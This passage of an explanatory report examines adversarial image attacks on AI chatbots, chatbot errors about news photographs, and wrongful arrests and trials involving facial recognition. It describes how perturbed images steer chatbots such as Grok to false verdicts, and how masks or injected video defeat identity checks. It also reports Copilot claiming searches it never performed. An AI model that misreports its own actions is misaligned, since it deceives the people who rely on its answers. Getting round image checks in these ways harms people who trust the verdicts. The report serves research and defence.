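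An attacker can offset some of these limits by testing pictures privately before posting one. If each try had a 22% chance of success, the lowest rate in the table, five independent tries would have a 71% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because versions of the same photograph are likely to succeed or fail together. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as lower bounds on what a motivated attacker could achieve.

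They describe no case of such an attack on a news picture outside a test, and write about it as something that might start to happen. The errors in the Minab and Ryanair cases occurred without any perturbation. An adversarial attack would be hard to spot, because a wrong answer about an altered picture looks like any other chatbot error unless somebody examines the file.

### Why not use something simpler?

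In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether real-world attackers need changes too small to notice, since someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. Carlini made a similar case in a 2021 talk about which adversarial attacks matter. In a talk the same year, Florian Tramèr, one of the ETH Zurich researchers, asked whether research on attacking machine learning matters at all.

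Two recent cases support the sceptics, because false content spread without anyone having to compute a gradient. In 2026 a journalist published a made-up blog post calling its author the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that leading chatbots repeated the claim as fact within 24 hours. DW reports that AI-manipulated images from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, passed through a French agency into the databases of several photo agencies, and from there to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL.

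The ETH Zurich team replies that these alternatives do not have the same effect. When users trust a chatbot to judge a picture, its false verdict is convincing because they have no sign that it is responding to a different picture from the one they see, as they would with a sticker or a crude forgery.

The reply is strongest for content filters. Someone who wants to spread a forbidden picture needs people to see it clearly, so covering or blurring it defeats the purpose. The reply is weaker for news, where a false caption takes no effort and a chatbot may get the picture wrong even when nobody has altered it. A perturbation does give the attacker more control over the error. Gemini's answers about the Minab photograph changed each time the journalists asked again, whereas an attacker can choose one false story and check in advance that several chatbots repeat it. A perturbation can also make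 image search fail, removing one of the main ways to expose a false caption. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how many people treat a chatbot's answer as final, and that number is small but growing.

### Signed records of origin

The most general remedy is for the camera to compute a short code from the image file and sign it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone can then check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes even one pixel by one step, the code no longer matches and the check fails. The check catches adversarial perturbations without using a neural network, so better attacks on neural networks cannot get round it. C2PA, an industry standard behind the label "Content Credentials", uses signed records of this kind, which can also list later edits.

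The main practical difficulty is that platforms resize and compress pictures, which breaks a simple signature just as tampering does. Cryptographers have worked on proofs that a published picture was made from a signed original using only permitted changes, such as cropping or resizing. Naveh and Tromer proposed one such system, PhotoProof, in 2016, and Datta and colleagues designed VerITAS in 2025 to do this at large scale. A perturbation is not a permitted change, so such a proof would fail for a picture altered in this way. Zhang and colleagues still call the approach a hypothetical solution.

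A valid record shows which device captured a picture and perhaps when, but not that the caption is true or that the scene was genuine. For example, someone could photograph a fake on a screen. For years, most real pictures will also lack a record, including those taken on old phones or passed through a site that removes such data. If people start to treat unsigned pictures as fake, they will be less likely to believe witnesses who don't have the right equipment.

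### Fuller answers, labels and corrections

A chatbot that describes what it perceives gives the user a chance to notice an attack. When asked an open question about an altered picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, Grok 4.2 warned against taking it in pregnancy and mentioned Roaccutane, the drug the attackers wanted it to recognise. A user with a box of Tylenol in front of them would see that something was wrong. The attackers removed this clue by adding a request to answer in one sentence. A platform could prevent this by showing a short description with every verdict, such as "a box of Roaccutane tablets", whatever the user asks.

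Asking a chatbot to describe the picture works best when the attack makes it mistake one object or person for another. It may do little against the "fake news" attack, where a chatbot could describe an astronaut on the moon correctly and still call the landing fabricated. The user also has to compare the description with the picture. A chatbot's account of how it reached its answer is less useful, since Copilot listed searches that it had not carried out.

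Zhang and colleagues also propose that platforms label AI verdicts as possibly manipulated, or show them to fewer people. A label on every verdict would be accurate, but it would not tell users which ones are wrong. Labels also call for caution because, in the headline experiment, uncertain AI verdicts raised belief in false headlines. Showing verdicts on pictures to fewer people would avoid this, but fewer people would then see the correct ones too.

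Published fact-checks can help chatbots correct their answers. After Full Fact published its articles, all the chatbots that had accepted the Ryanair picture gave the right answer. For an AI-made image of Earth attributed to the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers, but two other Gemini models did not. Corrections also do not always last. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Grok said a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza was from Yemen in 2018, acknowledged the error when users objected, and repeated the error the next day.

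Most chatbot corrections therefore depend on journalists' work and arrive after the first hours, when a picture spreads fastest. People who have already read the wrong answer may never see the new one, so the ETH Zurich team suggests that platforms send out retractions. Correcting the answer on one post also leaves the model's image encoder unchanged, so somebody can post the same altered file again with a different caption and get another false answer.

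## Trusting automated recognition in policing, security and identity checks

Wrongful arrests are the best-documented harm from automated recognition. No attack on the software appears in the public accounts of these arrests. In most cases, a face search returned an innocent person who looked like the suspect, and officers arrested that person without checking enough.

### How a lookalike ends up in jail

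In spring 2025 a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (Sottile, 2026) describes how the investigation went wrong. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had their own fraud case, searched for the photograph on a fake identity card using Clearview AI, a service that holds billions of pictures collected from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo did not have enough evidence to charge anybody, but it passed the result to detectives in Fargo, who wrongly assumed that it had also sent the surveillance pictures to the state's trained face recognition staff.

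An investigator then compared Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect and judged that the face, build and hairstyle matched (Thubron, *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her*). US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the fraud. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

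Fargo police say a probation violation or Lipps's resistance to extradition may explain part of her time in the Tennessee jail. The police chief admitted errors but would not rule Lipps out as a suspect. Lipps sued the city and a detective in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, had more evidence against Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025 a man bought a car and later found out that it was stolen. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card. Face recognition software returned Richardson with a score of 85%. The buyer and his brother, who had both spent about half an hour with the seller, then separately picked Richardson from a set of photographs. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* reports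 that prosecutors considered this enough for probable cause, the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest.

Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and more than 50 in Florida. Time sheets showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away when the seller met the buyer. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, his lawyer had spent months trying to present this evidence. Richardson lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office says that the software was only one of many tools and did not decide the case.

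The two witnesses were not independent evidence, because the software had already influenced what they saw. In a photo lineup, police place the suspect's picture among pictures of people who resemble him but are known to be innocent. A suspect found by a face search was chosen because he resembles the offender, so he will probably look more like the offender than the others do. A witness who looks for the closest face will therefore tend to pick him even when the offender isn't in the lineup. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* quotes this argument from a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

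Suppose a lineup has six pictures, and one shows an innocent man who resembles the culprit. Two witnesses guessing at random would both pick him about 3% of the time. If the resemblance leads each witness to pick him 60% of the time, both pick him 36% of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The 85% was a similarity score on the software's own scale, not the chance that Richardson had sold the car. Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, scored 93% and was also innocent. Police accused him of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant 300 miles from his home. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) lists facts that officers left out of their warrant request, including a restaurant employee's statement that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon had also told an officer by telephone about a scar running from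 his hairline to his nose, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

In September 2023, a casino's camera system in Reno, Nevada, wrongly matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer who came to the casino saw Killinger's valid driving licence, which had his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. But the officer suspected him of conspiring with licensing department staff and arrested him. In a 2026 deposition, the officer accepted that the arrest should never have happened.

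The table also includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective in Florence, Kentucky, wrongly identified as a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque.

| Person | What the software searched with | Other grounds for the arrest | Evidence against the match | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | Photograph on a fake identity card | An investigator's comparison of pictures | Bank records from Tennessee | More than 5 months |
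| Jalil Richardson | Surveillance video and a fake identity card | Two lineup identifications | Time sheets from North Carolina | About 12 weeks |
| Robert Dillon | Grainy surveillance pictures | One lineup identification | Home 300 miles away, no trace of his car nearby | One night |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Clear bank video | A detective's comparison of pictures | Proof that he was at work in Nebraska | 15 days |
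| Jason Killinger | A casino's live camera | None | Valid identity documents | Several hours |

A call to a bank or an employer would probably have cleared Lipps, Richardson and Osorio before their arrests. Four of the five lived hundreds of miles from the crime, which alone should have made the officers doubtful. False matches from very large databases typically live far from the crime, because most of an offender's lookalikes live somewhere else.

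### How many cases there are

As of June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom US police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after relying on a false face match. This count is a minimum. The ACLU named ten states whose police had made such arrests, but not Kentucky, where Osorio's case began.

Cases can stay hidden because defendants do not always learn that police used the software, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* records. In Osorio's case, the detective wrote in the criminal complaint only that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools".

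In mid-2024, US law enforcement was running about 2 million face recognition searches a year with Clearview alone. Comparing the fifteen known wrongful arrests with that figure understates the error rate, because most searches never lead to an arrest. A useful error rate would divide all wrongful arrests by all arrests that followed a search, and neither total is known.

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. NIST found unequal error rates in most of the algorithms it tested in 2019, though Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that error rates for the top-ranked algorithms now differ very little between groups. Equal error rates would not guarantee equal treatment. If a police database contains a disproportionate number of photographs of Black people, a search for a Black suspect covers more lookalikes.

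### A false alarm about a gun

In October 2025 a security system that looks for weapons in camera footage flagged a student at a Baltimore County high school as possibly carrying a firearm. He had an empty Doritos packet. Armed police handcuffed and searched him. By the school's account, security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help.

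Guns are so rare in schools that even a good detector will give mostly false alarms. If a gun appears on camera once a year and the system raises one false alarm a month, 12 of every 13 alerts are wrong. A school still has to take each alert seriously, so it needs a quick way to show the picture to everyone who responds. The system also offers little protection against a gun hidden in a bag.

### What an error rate of 0.0009% means

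Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a list of people police want to find. Western Australian police tested it from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near marked vehicles. The watchlist had about 4,000 people in the first week, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The final figures below come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The three-month figures come from a police update reported in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*.

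| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts as a share of faces | Wrong alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | More than 130,000 | 33 | 2 | About 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The police publish the share of scanned faces that trigger a wrong alert, which passers-by can use to judge their own risk of being wrongly flagged. An officer about to stop someone needs the share of alerts that are wrong, because that is the chance of stopping the wrong person. Nine alerts were wrong over the whole trial, or about one in 32. With so few errors, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.8%.

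The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many wanted people pass the camera. The trial produced 283 correct alerts and about 9 wrong ones. In a place with a tenth as many people from the watchlist, the same software would have given about 28 correct alerts and still about 9 wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of its alerts would have been wrong. A force that moves its cameras from a busy city centre to a quiet suburb can't assume that the share of wrong alerts will stay at 3.1%.

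Small trials are even less informative. In November 2025 the UK's immigration authorities tested live recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead and reported no wrong alerts (Biometric Update, *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*), but the cameras saw only about 7,500 faces. At the Australian rate, that many faces would produce 0.05 wrong alerts on average. Even at a rate of one in 2,500 faces, the trial would have had about a 5% chance of producing none.

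The nine errors in Western Australia did little harm compared with the American arrests. The police commissioner said officers spoke to all nine people and arrested none of them, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* distinguishes live systems from searches of recorded footage. A live system looks for someone whose identity the police already know, and an officer can ask the person in front of the camera for identification. A search of recorded footage may be how police first get a name for an unknown offender, and the person named may be far away and know nothing about it. Killinger's arrest illustrates that a live check protects people only if the officer believes what it shows.

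The trial figures omit people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, because nobody knows how many there were. A police force could estimate the number by adding volunteers to the list and sending them past the cameras.

### What the police gain

The Australian trial led to 122 arrests, and its alerts helped officers find ten people whose welfare concerned them. Of the first 79 arrests, 36 involved outstanding warrants. One of the people arrested was a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court over child sex offences. London's Metropolitan Police says live recognition helped in cases that led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that South Wales Police made only 93 arrests over seven years for more than £3.5 million, or about £38,000 per arrest, though annual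 spending and wrong alerts have both fallen steeply since 2017.

The best face recognition algorithms are very accurate in NIST's tests, and searches of recorded footage can give police a lead when they have no others. Witnesses also misidentify people, so a fair assessment would compare the technology's errors with those police would make without it, but nobody has measured the difference.

Arrest figures do not settle whether the benefit justifies scanning everyone, because they do not show how many of the people arrested the police would have found anyway. The head of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the police should also report how many of the 122 arrests end in convictions. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* puts the number of scans at about 45% of the state's population, though the cameras must have scanned many people more than once.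 The state's privacy regulator said that the police had not formally consulted it, and the police will evaluate the trial themselves.

The existing evidence suggests that live facial recognition searches for people with warrants are easier to defend than searches to identify an unknown face. A wrong live alert can end in a short conversation, but several police forces can share a wrong name before anyone speaks to the person named. Some critics want police to stop using facial recognition altogether, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, considers it too dangerous for law enforcement, but the evidence supports that position less well.

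### What a deliberate attack adds

The Australian system, with a watchlist of about 4,000, made roughly 5.5 billion comparisons and gave about one wrong alert per 600 million. Like NIST's accuracy tests, that rate covers ordinary errors and does not show how often the system would fail against an attacker.

In a one-to-one identity check, a false acceptance happens only when somebody claims to be another person, which is rarely an accident. Suppose 1,000 impostors try to open bank accounts in other people's names, and the false match rate is one in a million. If they all showed their own faces, the expected number of successes would be 0.001. If 100 of them instead used a mask or an injected video that works half the time, about 50 would succeed. A bank that quotes the false match rate as its fraud risk is therefore assuming that impostors won't try to fool the system.

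Evasion is harder to notice than impersonation. The wrongful arrests became known because innocent people protested, hired lawyers and produced time sheets. When a wanted man walks past a camera without triggering an alert, he has no reason to report it and officers have nothing to review. The miss also slightly improves the published figures, because his face is counted as scanned without error.

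An attacker may not need a calculated pattern to avoid recognition. After a murder in Cleveland, Ohio, in 2024, police had footage of the killer but could not run a face recognition search on it because his face was not visible. Officers instead ran the search on a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk who appeared on another camera six days later, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. A hat, mask or scarf that covers enough of the face prevents a match on any face recognition software. It also attracts less attention than a patterned shirt in a crowd on a cold day, and it keeps working after software updates. A calculated pattern makes more sense where guards would challenge a covered face.

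Fraudsters can mislead police without tampering with the software. The suspects in the Lipps, Richardson and Osorio cases all used false identity documents, and the man at the Kentucky bank showed his whole face to the camera. A fraudster could also put a stranger's photograph on a false document. If police search with that photograph, the software can correctly identify the stranger, so neither a better algorithm nor a stricter threshold would protect that person.

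Attackers could also try to tire officers out with false alerts. The Australian trial averaged about three alerts per deployment, few enough to check one by one. People wearing shirts printed with the faces of wanted men might produce dozens, and officers who have just dismissed 30 alerts may not look closely at the next.

None of the accounts of these arrests and trials describes a criminal who used a calculated perturbation. The documented frauds against identity checks used simpler methods, such as the masks and wigs in NIST's examples. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a physical attack on a commercial face identification service, but MITRE's own team carried it out as a test. The catalogue also includes a criminal case from China, in which two people replaced the camera feed to a government tax system's face check with prepared video and collected about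 $77 million through false invoices.

The lack of a known police case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because incident databases rely largely on news reports and a successful evasion would look like an ordinary missed match. But criminals have already used stolen photographs, masks and injected video, so a security manager with a limited budget should probably deal with those before printed patterns.

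### Court rulings and police rules

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a US federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to go ahead. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also refused the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law.

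According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the software had linked the bank's footage to a police photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. In the pictures filed with the court, Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. The police department's policy already treated a match as a lead that could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

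The ruling is narrow. The judge had to assume that the facts in Osorio's complaint were true, no jury has heard the case, and one district court's decision does not bind others. The ruling also concerns an uncorroborated match, while police in the Richardson and Dillon cases could point to witnesses. Police in Detroit also had a witness when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023. Facial recognition had falsely matched her, and the victim had picked her photograph from a lineup. In 2025 another federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

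Detroit has since adopted a rule that closes this gap. In 2024 the city settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020, and agreed that officers may not build a lineup on a face match alone. A match followed by a lineup identification is also no longer enough to seek an arrest warrant, so detectives must document independent evidence and a supervisor must review it. Eurasia Review turns this requirement into a test that any force could use, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and see what still connects the person to the crime. In the Lipps and Osorio cases, there would have been almost no other evidence.

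Courts need to know when police have used face recognition. In January 2025 an Ohio judge threw out evidence in a Cleveland murder case, comparing a face match to a tip from an anonymous informant. The detectives had not told the judge who issued the search warrant that they had used face recognition, or that the software had also returned other people as possible matches. Prosecutors appealed.

Other rules vary by police force. Since March 2026, Fargo has allowed only its criminal investigators to request face searches, with a commander's approval and only from state or federal agencies, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The directive would have barred Fargo's detectives from relying on West Fargo's match with Lipps, but it does not require independent evidence before an arrest. Under police policy in Western Australia,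 an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. A written policy works only if it is enforced, as Osorio's arrest shows. After Dillon's arrest, Jacksonville's sheriff said he would throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause, but Richardson's arrest also began with a match from the sheriff's office.

Britain has no separate law for police face recognition. The Home Office has consulted on a legal framework and, in October 2026, asked its scientific ethics committee to examine how police use the technology. British police run more than 25,000 searches of recorded images each month on their national database, so rules limited to live cameras would leave out much of their use of face recognition.

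The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows police to use live recognition in public places only for specified purposes, and forbids decisions that harm someone legally if they are based solely on the system's output. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that identify people at a distance, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest. A police force that bought software in 2026 therefore could not count on the duty being in force.

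The EU AI Act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes software whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A bank's selfie check therefore generally falls outside Article 15, even though impostors have the most reason to attack this type of system.

NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks covers both uses, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum performance. A buyer can still use its categories in a contract, for example by asking the supplier for separate results against masks, injected video and calculated perturbations, with the match threshold and what the attacker was assumed to know stated for each.
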